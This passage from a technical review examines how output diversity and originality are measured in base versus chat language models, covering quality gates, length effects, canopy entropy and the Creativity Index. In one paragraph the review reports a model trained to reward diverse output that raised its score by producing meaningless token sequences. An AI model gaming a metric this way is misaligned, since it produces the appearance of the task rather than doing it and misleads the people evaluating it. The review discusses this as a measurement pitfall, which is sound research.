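| Base to reinforcement learning | +1.54 | −0.66 | −2.12 |
| SFT to reinforcement learning | +2.49 | −1.20 | −2.29 |

All the changes are statistically significant except the lexical and neural changes from base to SFT. On the same programs, post-training raised one kind of diversity and usually lowered the other two.

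### Why the scores move in opposite directions

Effective semantic diversity is the product of two fractions:

different valid / all = (valid / all) × (different valid / valid)

Post-training can raise the first fraction so much that the product rises even though the second fraction falls. Suppose the base model in the coffee example had written only three jokes, each with its own pun. Its score would be 3/16 × 3/3 = 0.19. The chat model would score higher, at 15/16 × 4/15 = 0.25, even though most of its jokes repeat a pun.

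Shypula and colleagues found this pattern when they compared only valid programs. Models trained with reinforcement learning had many more duplicates than SFT models, with an effect size of −3.12. That comparison does not include base models, so it does not show how much less diverse a chat model's valid programs are than its base model's.

Coding style adds to the disagreement. Programs that compute N² and N³ can differ by a single character, so they look nearly identical on lexical and neural measures even though they do different things when run. A chat model that always uses the same layout and variable names can therefore score low on both measures and still write many different programs. The lexical and neural scores also include programs that fail to run, which probably raises the base models' scores.

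To compare valid programs, the study replaces the count with the probability that two programs differ. The fraction of different programs falls as a sample grows, so two models with the same range of ideas would get different fractions if one had more valid outputs. Using the pairwise probability is equivalent to drawing two answers from each model and counting the ideas, because the expected count is one plus the probability that the two answers differ. For the valid coffee jokes, the probabilities are 0.89 and 0.67. Larger draws reveal more of the rare ideas.

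When invalid outputs stay in the sample, pairwise scores also need a rule for the distance between a valid and an invalid output. The formula in the main text sets this distance to 1, while the appendix sets it to 0. In the coffee example, the base model scores 0.74 and the chat model 0.71 under the first rule, but 0.21 and 0.58 under the second. The published results for programs avoid this problem because they use either the count or valid programs alone, but the choice of rule could reverse the ranking in another study.

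### From programs to writing

Nobody can run a story to see whether it works. For creative writing, Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score the quality of each text and the similarity of pairs of texts, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a pair is

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

This measure weights diversity by quality instead of excluding texts below a quality threshold. It multiplies the dissimilarity of two texts (one minus their similarity) by the quality of each. Two dissimilar texts of low quality (0.3 each, with a similarity of 0.3) score 0.06, while two similar texts of high quality (0.9 each, with a similarity of 0.7) score 0.24.

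On 100 story prompts, post-trained models again had higher effective diversity than base models (effect size 1.50) and lower diversity before the weighting (−3.60). Their lexical diversity rose instead of falling, as it did in the Olmo 3 stories. The main result therefore has the same direction for stories as for programs.

The size of the differences is clearer in the study's raw scores for writing. The table shows these scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, averaged over the three prompts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

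| Model | Quality | Diversity before weighting | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |
| Meta's chat version | 28.6 | 51.0 | 4.0 |

After DPO, Tulu 3's diversity was 44% of the base model's before weighting and 206% after weighting. On the weighted score, direct prompting already exceeds the base model's level, so a diversity prompt has no gap to close.

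These figures only partly match the paper's summary, which reports a large rise in effective diversity from SFT to reinforcement learning, while the table shows a slight fall. The study used two sets of writing prompts, which may explain the discrepancy. Meta's smaller chat model and its 70-billion-parameter one also scored less than half as high as their base models. The judge rated the smaller chat model's writing below even its base model's, which suggests that the prompts did not suit it. The claim that post-training raises effective diversity in writing is therefore well supported for Tulu but doubtful for Meta's chat models.

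The advantage of preference training was also weaker on brainstorming, which is closer to what people use diversity prompts for. Preference-tuned models had no clear lead over SFT models on ten brainstorming requests.

### What a quality gate can hide

A diversity score that counts only valid answers can rise because a model gives more valid answers, even if those answers are no more varied. From SFT to reinforcement learning, Tulu 3's effective diversity barely changed, but its diversity before weighting fell by half. The effective score alone doesn't show that the model became both more reliable and more repetitive.

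Whether invalid outputs matter depends on how much work it takes to discard them. A programmer can run every program automatically and keep those that work, so the fair comparison is between equal numbers of valid answers. If half of a base model's outputs are valid, 30 samples yield about 15 valid ones, as many as the chat model in the coffee example gives in 16 samples. A person who has to read every failed joke will care more about the number of good jokes per 16 samples.

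Whether prompting restores base-model diversity is a question about range, so equal-sized draws suit it better than a count per sample. Decomposing the Olmo 3 scores showed substantial narrowing among correct answers on most of the tasks tested, which also suggests that failures explain only part of the loss. NoveltyBench's second score, utility_k, serves a more practical purpose because it adds up the quality of each new answer.

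Comparing equal numbers of valid answers from each model limits the comparison to the number the less reliable model produces. If the base model gives two valid answers to a request, only two from the chat model can be used, and if it gives none, the request is dropped. The remaining requests may be the easy ones, and small sets of answers rarely include a model's less common ideas. A study would need to sample the base model many times per request to avoid these problems.

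### Comparing curves over temperature

Another approach scores quality and diversity separately at a range of temperatures, which gives each model a curve instead of a single point. Massimo Caccia and colleagues used such temperature sweeps to compare earlier text generators. Shypula and colleagues credit Hugh Zhang and colleagues with introducing the idea of a trade-off between quality and diversity in text generation, in a 2020 evaluation of sampling methods.

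The invented scores below show why a single temperature can mislead.

| Model and temperature | Average quality (1 to 10) | Different answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 1.0 | 3 | 8 |
| Base, 0.6 | 5 | 4 |
| Chat, 1.0 | 8 | 3 |
| Chat, 1.4 | 5 | 5 |

The base model gives many more distinct answers at a temperature of 1.0, but the chat model gives slightly more when both are at a quality of 5. The comparison at equal quality is possible only because both curves reach that quality. If no temperature makes the base model's answers as good as the chat model's, the curves cannot show which model would be more varied at the chat model's usual quality.

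Wang and colleagues used such curves to test base-aligned collaboration, their method of choosing between a base model and its chat model for each word. They combined 11 measures of diversity with two of quality and summarised the curves in two numbers, coverage and dominance. Coverage is the area under a method's curve, which is large when the method keeps both quality and diversity high over a range of settings. Dominance is a method's share of the best combined curve, the points that no other method beats on both quality and diversity.

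On measures of meaning, coverage was 0.098 for the base models, 0.104 for the chat models and 0.360 for the best version of the collaboration. The base and chat models had similar coverage because each did well on only one of the two scores. On lexical measures, the chat models had a coverage of 0.269 and the highest dominance, at 49%. Wang and colleagues attribute that dominance to high temperatures, at which the chat models wrote long, poor text that inflated the lexical scores. Plotting a curve therefore does not remove the influence of invalid text if the diversity score rewards it.

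The best prompting methods had a dominance of only 2.2% on measures of meaning. The study gives no coverage for these methods, apparently because it tested each one at a single setting. A method with one point has fewer chances to appear on the best curve than one with several, so the low dominance is weaker evidence against prompting than it looks. Running each diversity prompt at several temperatures would make the comparison fairer.

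A simpler use of the same idea is to match quality before comparing diversity. Using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Wang and colleagues adjusted the collaboration until its average quality equalled that of min-p sampling on the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. The collaboration then had 15% of its outputs below a similarity of 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p. Worse answers are therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

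### Quality scores that favour typical text

Every method so far depends on a quality score, and that score may penalise unusual answers. The verbalized sampling study found that people tend to prefer the more probable of two answers. A reward model trained on such preferences could learn the same preference, and a quality gate based on that model would remove good answers because they are rare.

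In the coffee example, suppose a judge rejects every joke whose pun occurs only once. The base model loses two jokes and keeps six, which cover three puns. The chat model loses one and keeps 14, which also cover three. Both models now have three different valid jokes per 16 samples, instead of five and four. If six valid jokes are drawn from each model, the expected number of different jokes is 2.6 for the chat model and three for the base model. The chat model's share retained therefore rises from 66% to 87%, although neither model has changed.

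Wang and colleagues' curves use two measures of quality. One is perplexity under the chat model, which is low when the chat model assigns a text high probability, so an unusual answer can count as poor simply because the chat model would be unlikely to write it. The other is a reward model, which does not have this preference built in but may have learned a similar one.

Automatic quality scores can miss large differences that human raters see. The chat model and the collaboration had nearly equal automatic scores, 5.93 and 5.85, but four expert annotators rated the collaboration's answers much higher on NoveltyBench (4.04 against 2.83 out of 5) and somewhat higher on WildChat (3.83 against 3.44). A gate based on such a score could therefore exclude answers that people like. The automatic score may favour typical text, but other errors could have the same effect.

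A judge's quality scores can also include novelty. For some of their creative-writing tests, Shypula and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1-mini to include originality and the avoidance of clichés among the criteria for a good story. Quality and diversity then overlap, so it is harder to tell which of them changed. Running programs avoids both kinds of bias, which is its main advantage over using a judge.

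### Distance through nonsense

Conversations between models provide the clearest case of invalid text being counted as diversity. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to one another for hundreds of rounds without a set topic. They embedded the text of every ten rounds and measured how far each conversation had moved from its beginning and how far apart separate conversations were at the same stage.

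They then tried 13 kinds of intervention, including higher temperatures, different prompts and mixtures of models. The only one that significantly increased the distance between conversations was reinforcement learning that rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for diverse output. In the transcripts, each conversation had degenerated into repeating its own sequence of often meaningless tokens, and because the sequences differed, the conversations were far apart in embedding space. Vocabulary stopped growing early, and distance within conversations did not reliably rise.

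The experiment had only three conversations per condition and did not compare base models with chat models. But it shows that a model trained to increase distance can do so without producing any new ideas, and that the score alone is not enough to detect this.

Nonsense can also lower an embedding score. When Kong and colleagues increased the temperature from 0 to 2 in Microsoft's Phi-4, the number of different words grew about 36-fold, while the distance between conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02. A plausible explanation is that encoders give similar embeddings to different random texts. A base model's invalid outputs could therefore raise or lower its embedding diversity, depending on how similar their embeddings are. Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the score, so researchers have to identify the invalid outputs and recompute diversity without them.

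To prevent this kind of failure, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards an answer during training for its distance from the nearest of five others only if a reward model scores it above a threshold. The threshold is calculated for each request from the scores of five answers the model gave before training. It equals the lowest score plus a fraction of the difference between the highest score and the average. Separate penalties discourage the model from increasing distance by switching languages or writing too much.

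A threshold of this kind adapts to hard requests, but answers only have to be about as good as those the model already gave. In a comparison with a base model, the result would depend heavily on which model's answers set the threshold. Using the chat model's answers might exclude nearly everything the base model writes, but if the threshold came from the base model's own answers, most of its failures might pass.

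## Differences in length: one long answer against several short ones

Chat models usually write longer answers than their base models, and length alone can change a diversity score. Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, scored 500 news articles twice, once in full and once with only the first three sentences of each. Their n-gram diversity score is the sum of distinct-1 to distinct-4, so its maximum is 4. The three-sentence openings averaged 76 words and scored 3.04, while the full articles averaged 452 words and scored 2.64.

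Length correlated most strongly with scores that count different words or word sequences, moderately with scores that compare pairs of texts, and weakly with self-BLEU. The expectation-adjusted distinct score corrects for the number of words, but length also affects comparisons in other ways.

### Shared phrases and diluted detail

Long answers have room for material that would suit almost any answer to the same request, such as an introduction, a warning and a closing summary. Two chat answers that give different advice may share most of this material, whereas a one-line base-model answer contains only the advice.

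Embeddings also lose detail as texts get longer. Many encoders average the vectors of all the tokens in a text, and Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, point out that this can dilute differences between long texts. A simplified model shows how. Suppose that each sentence's vector is the sum of a topic vector of length 1, which all sentences share, and a random vector of its own with an average squared length of s. If a text's embedding is the average of its k sentences, the random parts partly cancel out, and the similarity of two texts is about

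cos = 1 / (1 + s/k)

With s = 1, the mean pairwise distance is 0.50 for texts of one sentence, 0.20 for four sentences and 0.06 for 16, even though the sentences are equally varied in all three cases. Real encoders do more than average a text's sentences together, so the true effect of length may be smaller.

Some scores rise with length instead. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) caution in *Diverse, not Short* that divergent semantic integration, the average embedding distance between the words of a text, tends to favor longer stories.

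### Several ideas in one answer

Suppose a base model and its chat model each answer the question "How do I stop hiccups?" four times. Each base answer has ten words and names one remedy: holding your breath, sipping cold water, swallowing sugar or biting a lemon. Each chat answer has 80 words and names all four.

| Measure | Base | Chat | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 4 | 1 | 25% |
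| Different remedies in all four answers | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Remedies in one answer | 1 | 4 | 400% |
| Different remedies per 100 words | 10 | 1.25 | 13% |

The choice of unit also affects experiments with diversity prompts. Under direct prompting, this chat model already names all four remedies in one answer. If a user asks it for a list of four remedies and a researcher scores each item as a separate answer, the number of different answers rises from one to four, even though the prompt has added no remedies. For requests like this, part of the gain from list prompting may come only from dividing a long answer into short ones.

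As with NoveltyBench's counts, a small sample can miss much of the base model's range. If each base-model answer gave one of 12 equally likely remedies, four answers would contain 3.5 different remedies on average, fewer than a single chat answer contains. Twenty answers would contain 9.9 on average.

### Base answers gathered into one response

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that real chat models behave much like the one in the hiccup example. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics (ConflictingQA) and 50 open-ended questions from an earlier dataset (LIMA-OE), such as who the greatest woman in history is. They mainly compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version.

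For each question, they sampled five answers at a temperature of 0.5 and reduced each answer to its set of word stems. They compared answers using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of stems two answers share divided by the number of distinct stems across both.

| Model | ConflictingQA: similarity | Average length | LIMA-OE: similarity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.17 | 37 | 0.11 | 149 |
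| Llama 2 base with example answers | 0.23 | 203 | 0.24 | 261 |
| Llama 2 chat | 0.36 | 412 | 0.34 | 552 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 98 | 0.36 | 355 |

The chat model's answers were longer and more alike than the base model's. Length can't fully explain the similarity, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers on controversial topics were less than a quarter as long as Llama 2 chat's and even more alike.

To find out whether the chat model leaves out useful content, Lake and colleagues compared each chat answer with five base answers. They measured coverage with Jaccard similarity and with GPT-4 ratings of how fully the chat answer covered each base answer's information. GPT-4 also rated how helpful each base answer was. The chat answer usually covered the helpful base answers, and the base answers with a lot of information missing from it tended to be unhelpful. They conclude that the chat model combines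 in one response the useful information that the base model spreads over several.

The lexical score only weakly supports this conclusion because it depends on length. If a base answer has 20 stems and a chat answer's 200 stems include all of them, the similarity is still only 0.10. A longer base answer would probably overlap more with the chat answer and also seem more helpful, so length could produce the same pattern.

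GPT-4's coverage rating avoids this problem because it is based only on what the chat answer lacks. But the helpfulness rating applies to the whole base answer, so a one-line answer with a good, unusual remedy might get a low rating for being short. The remedy's absence from the chat answer would then not count as a loss.

The clearest evidence comes from the positions the answers took. GPT-4 classified five answers to each controversial question as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most base-model answers took one side, while the chat model's answers were "both" much more often and were more consistent with each other. In terms that Lake and colleagues take from earlier work, Overton pluralism (several views within one answer) replaced distributional pluralism (different views in different answers). Entropy over answers measures only the loss of distributional pluralism. Three "yes" and two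 "no" answers have an entropy of 0.67, while five "both" answers have an entropy of 0, although each presents both sides.

One long answer that combines several short ones preserves diversity if the user wants the information and can get all of it from that answer. Someone with hiccups loses nothing by reading four remedies at once, as long as the base model gave no other good ones. Diversity is lost when each answer has to be a single thing, such as a joke, a story or a name for a café. If a chat model merges four plots into one story, the user can't choose among the four. An answer that presents both sides of a question also doesn't show how often the base model gave each one.

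Lake and colleagues tested only questions of the first kind, and their comparisons with base models used models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their findings therefore do not conflict with the repeated plots and names that other researchers found in chat models' stories.

### Imitating a chat model by prompting its base model

Lake and colleagues also tried to make the base model answer like its chat version without changing its weights. Their first prompt contained three questions with answers written by people. They then replaced those answers with the chat model's own, and after that chose examples that resembled the new question. The most helpful version also included GPT-4's summary of the chat answer that the base model was supposed to imitate.

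With the summary, the similarity of the base model's answers to the chat model's reached 0.33 on LIMA-OE and 0.31 on ConflictingQA. The chat model's answers had similarities to one another of 0.34 and 0.36, respectively. The comparison favors the base model because its figures apparently use the closest of five attempts, while the chat model's are averages over all pairs. The summary also gives the base model much of the content.

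To restore base-model diversity, a chat model must be able to produce the range of answers its base model gives. Even if the base model imitated the chat model perfectly, that would show only that the base model can produce the chat model's answers.

In the simplest version of the experiment, on LIMA-OE, adding the three human-written examples raised the base model's similarity from 0.11 to 0.24, more than halfway to the chat model's 0.34. Part of the measured difference between base and chat models may therefore come from writing long answers in the style of an assistant, which a prompt can also make a base model do.

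### Canopy entropy

Cheng and colleagues combine length and content in a single measure, canopy entropy. They picture all possible outputs as a tree in which each token is a branch and each finished output ends in a leaf. To estimate the size of the tree, they follow these steps:

1. At each point in an output, calculate the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, with stopping as one of the options.
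2. Add up these entropies until the output ends.
3. Average the totals over many outputs and prompts.

They prove that for a given prompt, the expected total is

canopy entropy = H(N) + H(Y | N)

where N is the length of the output and Y is its text. The first term measures uncertainty about length, and the second measures uncertainty about the text once the length is known. The exponential of the total is the effective number of outputs.

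In the paper's example, a model writes two words half the time, choosing each from 100 equally likely ones. The other half of the time, it writes ten words, choosing each from two equally likely ones. Uncertainty about length contributes ln 2 = 0.69 to the canopy entropy, and word choice contributes the average of 2 ln 100 and 10 ln 2, which is 8.07. The total is 8.76, equivalent to about 6,400 equally likely texts.

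Two other scores adjust for length. Generation perplexity divides the total entropy by the average length and then takes the exponential, which gives exp(8.76/6) = 4.3 options per word. The branching factor averages the entropy per word within each text, averages the results over texts, and then takes the exponential, which gives exp((ln 100 + ln 2)/2) = 14.1. The branching factor is higher because it gives the short, varied texts as much weight as the long, predictable ones.

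The study compares base and chat versions of three models on mathematics, programming, sentence completion and stories. Each task has 100 prompts, with 100 outputs per prompt. The table shows the results for stories, with the base model first. The main experiment used only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and a repeat used the 5,000 most likely.

| Model | Branching factor | Canopy entropy | Canopy entropy, 5,000 tokens |
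|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.03 → 2.11 | 445 → 454 | 626 → 469 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.24 → 3.07 | 1,320 → 471 | 1,996 → 973 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.68 → 2.16 | 692 → 892 | 878 → 917 |

The branching factor fell for every model on every task. Canopy entropy rose only for Qwen's and Gemma's stories, apparently because the chat models wrote longer stories, which made up for having fewer options at each step. But in the repeat, Qwen's score fell by 25% and Gemma's increase shrank from 29% to 4%, less than its standard error. So there is little evidence that post-training enlarged the range of possible stories.

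The claim that fine-tuned models convey information better rests partly on the correlation between an output's length and its entropy per token. A negative correlation means longer outputs are more predictable. Fine-tuning raised the correlation in 11 of 12 comparisons. For stories, it rose from −0.27 to 0.16 in Qwen, from −0.24 to −0.13 in Llama and from −0.17 to −0.02 in Gemma. Longer stories were therefore still slightly more predictable in the Llama and Gemma chat models. Repetition loops in long base outputs could explain some of the difference. Entropy per token reflects variety in wording as well as in ideas.

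The rest of the claim comes from a regression that predicts the mean pairwise distance between embeddings from entropy per token, length, task and type of model. Higher entropy was associated with greater distance, and the slope was almost three times as steep for chat models as for base models (2.01 versus 0.69). The coefficients imply the following distances for sentence completion at the regression's reference length.

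| Entropy per token | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.45 | 0.69 |

At equal entropy, either type of model can be more diverse. Chat models usually have much lower entropy per token than their base models, so comparing them at equal entropy removes much of the change that post-training caused. The steeper slope reflects how chat models use their remaining uncertainty, but it does not mean they kept their base models' diversity.

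### Explanations matched for length

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, controlled for length more directly. They had base and chat versions of three models answer multiple-choice questions and sampled five explanations of up to 100 tokens each for every question. They kept only questions on which both versions chose the same answer, which left 904 to 1,104 of the 1,200 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. They then paired the explanations by length and cut the longer one in each pair to match the shorter.

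The table shows the change in each score from base to chat model, before and after matching. Distinct-2 pools the five explanations, so repetition within a single explanation also lowers it.

| Model | Distinct-2: all | Matched | 1 − self-BLEU: all | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.034 | −0.001 | −0.080 | −0.036 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.031 | +0.050 | −0.088 | −0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.022 | +0.053 | −0.041 | −0.012 |

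Proskurina and colleagues conclude that the changes persist after matching. The changes did keep their direction, but the drop in one minus self-BLEU shrank by 22% for Mistral, 55% for Qwen and 71% for Llama. Some of this reduction may come from using only questions with the same answer. For Mistral and Llama, the chat model's explanations had more varied word pairs overall than the base model's but resembled one another more. This could happen if the base models repeated themselves within an explanation.

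The study also tested whether more confident models give less varied explanations. On all three benchmarks, the chat models put more probability on their chosen answers and reported higher confidence, often with little gain in accuracy. Lexical diversity did not consistently fall with uncertainty, so a measure of confidence can't replace a measure of diversity. For 62% of CommonsenseQA questions, Mistral's uncertainty fell while distinct-2 rose, but for 78%, its uncertainty and one minus self-BLEU both fell.

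### Ways to control for length

Truncation is the simplest remedy for differences in length. Shaib and colleagues tested it using the compression ratio, which measures how many times smaller a compression program makes a text and is higher for repetitive text. Before truncation, the ratio was 2.62 for full articles and 2.37 for their opening sentences. After every text was cut to the length of the shortest one for the same article, both ratios were about 2.27.

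However, truncation leaves only the openings to compare, and these may be the least varied part of a chat answer. The first ten words of an 80-word answer about hiccups might be "Hiccups are usually harmless and stop by themselves within minutes", which names no remedy. In one of the two news datasets, the compression ratio of Llama 2's summaries rose from 2.54 to 2.96 after truncation, while every other source's fell. A stock opening could cause this, although Llama 2's ratio fell in the other dataset. Truncation also hides repetition later in the text, and adding a shorter source means recalculating all the scores.

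Matching lengths keeps answers whole. Researchers can ask both models for the same length, but this changes the request, and a base model may not follow it. They can also select answers of similar length. Deshpande and colleagues did this when choosing pairs of stories to train a model for diversity, and allowed a difference of at most five words. Under an earlier method without this rule, the preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. But selection can leave an unusual sample. In the hiccup example, it would keep only the chat model's rare one-line answers or the base model's rare long ones.

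To avoid discarding answers, Deshpande and colleagues also ranked each story's lexical diversity against stories of the same word count, drawn from a collection of 800,000 stories. The rank depends on the source of the reference stories, which came from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It measures variety within a single story, so comparing sets of answers this way would require a reference collection of sets.

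Regression uses all the data, but it needs base and chat answers of similar length. On ConflictingQA, Llama 2's base answers had an average length of 37 and its chat answers 412, so a regression would rely heavily on extrapolation. Regression can also remove real differences in content. If a chat answer is longer because it names four remedies instead of one, adjusting for length removes part of the effect of the extra remedies.

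Splitting answers into separate claims handles the hiccup example most directly, because it finds the same four remedies in both sets. Lake and colleagues used a similar measure, GPT-4's coverage rating, but applied it to whole answers. The result depends on how finely the researcher divides the text, because "sip cold water" and "drink slowly" could be one remedy or two. Long answers contribute more claims, so it is fairer to compare equal numbers of claims drawn from each set. Pooling the claims hides repetition between answers, so a researcher should also count how many new claims each further answer adds. In the hiccup example, the base answers after the first add three new claims in total, and the chat answers after the first add none. Splitting works less well for stories, because two plots can contain the same events in a different order.

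## Originality measured against existing text

The scores described so far compare a model's answers with one another or rate their quality, but they do not show whether anybody had already written the same thing. Suppose a chat model gives ten different metaphors for time, such as money, a river and a thief, and all ten are stock metaphors. Another model answers ten times that time is a dentist who hums while he drills. If nobody has written that before, all ten of its answers are original, although they contain only one idea.

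Researchers use "originality" and "novelty" for both properties. NoveltyBench counts differences among a model's own answers. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) defines an idea's originality as one minus the share of the model's own answers that express it. The river would score 0.9 and the dentist 0 under that definition.

A model's individual answers can also improve while its variety falls. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) tested five base models and their chat versions by having them list ten unrelated words and scoring how far apart the words' meanings were. The chat models scored higher on average (81.4 against 77.4), but across 40 answers they used only 97 different words, compared with the base models' 296.

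### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, measure how much of a text someone could assemble from pieces of existing web pages. For a minimum length L, a word counts as unique if it belongs to no sequence of L or more words that also occurs in a reference collection. L-uniqueness is the fraction of unique words, and the Creativity Index adds it up over a range of lengths:

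Creativity Index = Σ uniq(L)

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard range as 5 to 12 words, so the maximum is 8. For example, a 20-word text might contain one eight-word sequence found on the web and, elsewhere, a five-word one.

| Minimum length L | Words in a match | L-uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 0.35 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 8 | 0.60 each |
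| 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0 | 1.00 each |

The index is 0.35 + 3 × 0.60 + 4 × 1.00 = 6.15.

To find the matches, a program starts at each word and looks for the longest sequence that also occurs in the collection. If a sequence occurs there, so does that sequence without its first word. The program can therefore continue from where the last match ended, and it needs at most two look-ups per word. A second version also accepts close paraphrases, which it finds by comparing the embeddings of individual words.

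The index suits paragraphs better than short answers. "Time is money" has only three words, so it cannot contain a five-word match and gets the maximum score of 8.

Lu and colleagues measured the originality of human writing and text from five models, including ChatGPT and the chat version of Llama 2, by comparing both with a collection of 900 million web documents. The models continued a novel, poem or speech from its first sentence. For human texts that were already online, the researchers removed documents that copied or quoted them from the collection. Counting only exact matches, the human texts scored higher for originality than the models' texts, by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches.

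Lu and colleagues also compared three base models (GPT-3, Llama 2 and OLMo) with their aligned versions on novels. Alignment lowered the index by 30.1% when only exact matches counted, but by just 8.9% when paraphrases also counted. This suggests that the aligned models mostly lost unusual wording. The researchers speculate that these models had settled on styles that raters like.

By contrast, the human lead on novels grew from 52% to 103% when paraphrases counted. If the chat models in the two comparisons scored about the same, the base models reached roughly 94% of the human score on exact matches and 54% with paraphrases included. A chat model that matched its base would then reuse exact phrases about as rarely as published authors, but would still paraphrase existing text far more often.

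Differences between human books can be as large as the effect of alignment. *The Hunger Games* scored 35% higher than *Twilight* (equivalently, *Twilight* scored 26% lower). The index therefore depends heavily on which authors represent human writing, and Lu and colleagues deliberately chose professionals.

Prompting had little effect. Lu and colleagues told ChatGPT to be "bold and creative", to push for original twists, or to act as a creative writer, and found no significant difference between the prompts (p = 0.23). They did not ask for several answers at once.

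Newer models are harder to score because they were trained on text that the collection lacks, so phrases they reuse from that text look original. For GPT-4, the researchers replaced the web pages with text written by three other chat models. Human novels scored 30% higher than GPT-4's, but this comparison measures how much GPT-4's writing resembles that of other models, not how much it reuses existing writing.

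### Unseen sequences and quality

Random words would score very well on the Creativity Index. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, therefore combine originality with quality. Originality *o* is the fraction of an output's n-grams that do not occur in the model's own training data, and quality *q* is a rating by GPT-4o, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The novelty of the output is their harmonic mean:

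novelty = 2oq / (o + q)

If 12 of a poem's 20 n-grams are unseen, its originality is 0.60. If its quality is 0.75, its novelty is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. A string of random words with an originality of 1 and a quality of 0.10 has a novelty of only 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two scores is 0.55.

The study calculates novelty for each output before averaging. A model that writes one original but worthless poem (originality 1, quality 0) and one perfect copy (originality 0, quality 1) has an average novelty of 0, even though its average originality and quality are both 0.5.

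Padmakumar and colleagues tested three tasks with 250 prompts each: finishing a children's story, writing one line of poetry to a specification, and solving a practical problem with everyday objects. The table gives quality, then originality for six-word sequences, for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. The base model was given five example answers before each task. "Asked for novelty" means that the researchers defined novel output in the prompt and asked the chat model to reason towards it. In each of the three rounds of denial prompting, GPT-4o lists the concepts in an answer, and the next prompt forbids them.

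| Model and prompt | Stories | Poetry | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with examples | 0.77, 0.62 | 0.39, 0.57 | 0.46, 0.75 |
| Chat, ordinary prompt | 0.85, 0.68 | 0.62, 0.87 | 0.62, 0.78 |
| Chat, asked for novelty | 0.78, 0.69 | 0.59, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.77 |
| Chat, denial prompting | 0.74, 0.73 | 0.59, 0.90 | 0.56, 0.78 |

Under the ordinary prompt, the chat model already outperformed its base model on both scores in every task, so by this measure there was no lost originality for prompting to restore. Average novelty rose from 0.66 in the base model to 0.74 in the chat model for stories, from 0.32 to 0.67 for poetry and from 0.52 to 0.66 for problems.

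The two novelty prompts made stories and poetry slightly more original but slightly worse, with a small net gain in novelty. On practical problems, they lowered quality without increasing originality. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that post-training helps far more than prompting.

The base model's originality score also depends on its prompt. Its score for poetry rose from 0.57 to 0.61 when the five examples in the prompt came from the most novel tenth of a held-out set.

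The study also concludes that text written by models is less novel than text written by people, but its reference stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the story task does not compare models with people. On poetry, the chat model scored higher than the reference lines.

These results conflict with the drop in originality Lu and colleagues found after alignment. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest the reference text may explain the difference, since they searched the model's own training data and Lu and colleagues searched a general web collection. The tasks also differ, and a line of poetry that must contain a particular literary device leaves less room for stock phrases than the next paragraphs of a novel. The rise in originality comes from one pair of models and the drop from three, so neither result is well established.

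### What expert writers call creative

A model can produce unseen text without a new idea, for example by adding arbitrary adjectives to the metaphor "time is a river." Conversely, a familiar phrase can be inventive in the right place.

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how far n-gram novelty differs from creativity as judged by professional writers. Twenty-six writers read 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction and 50 passages on the same content by two OLMo models. A follow-up added five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. An expression counted as creative only if the writers judged that it made sense alone, fitted the context and seemed original. The researchers scored each expression's n-gram novelty by how improbable its words were, given the longest matching sequences in the OLMo training data.

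An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty was associated with roughly double the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. But when writers judged expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty, they called them not creative about 91% of the time.

That figure partly reflects how rare creative expressions are. The writers found about 7% of the preselected expressions original. If 7% of all expressions were creative and a perfect measure put all of them in its top quarter, 72% of that quarter would still be uncreative. The creative expressions that the measure missed are better evidence against it. A quarter of the expressions that writers called creative had below-average n-gram novelty, including "Even when you're here, you're not here". GPT-5's "whisper that embarrassed the chairs" had very high n-gram novelty, but a writer judged that it did not fit its context.

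The score's meaning also depends on who wrote the text, which is the more serious problem when comparing writers. In the OLMo passages, expressions with higher n-gram novelty were less likely to fit their context, but the human passages showed no such relation. Two sources with equal n-gram novelty could therefore differ in how much of it comes from misplaced words. The study did not compare base models with their chat versions, but base models drift off the task more often, so the same problem could easily affect that comparison.

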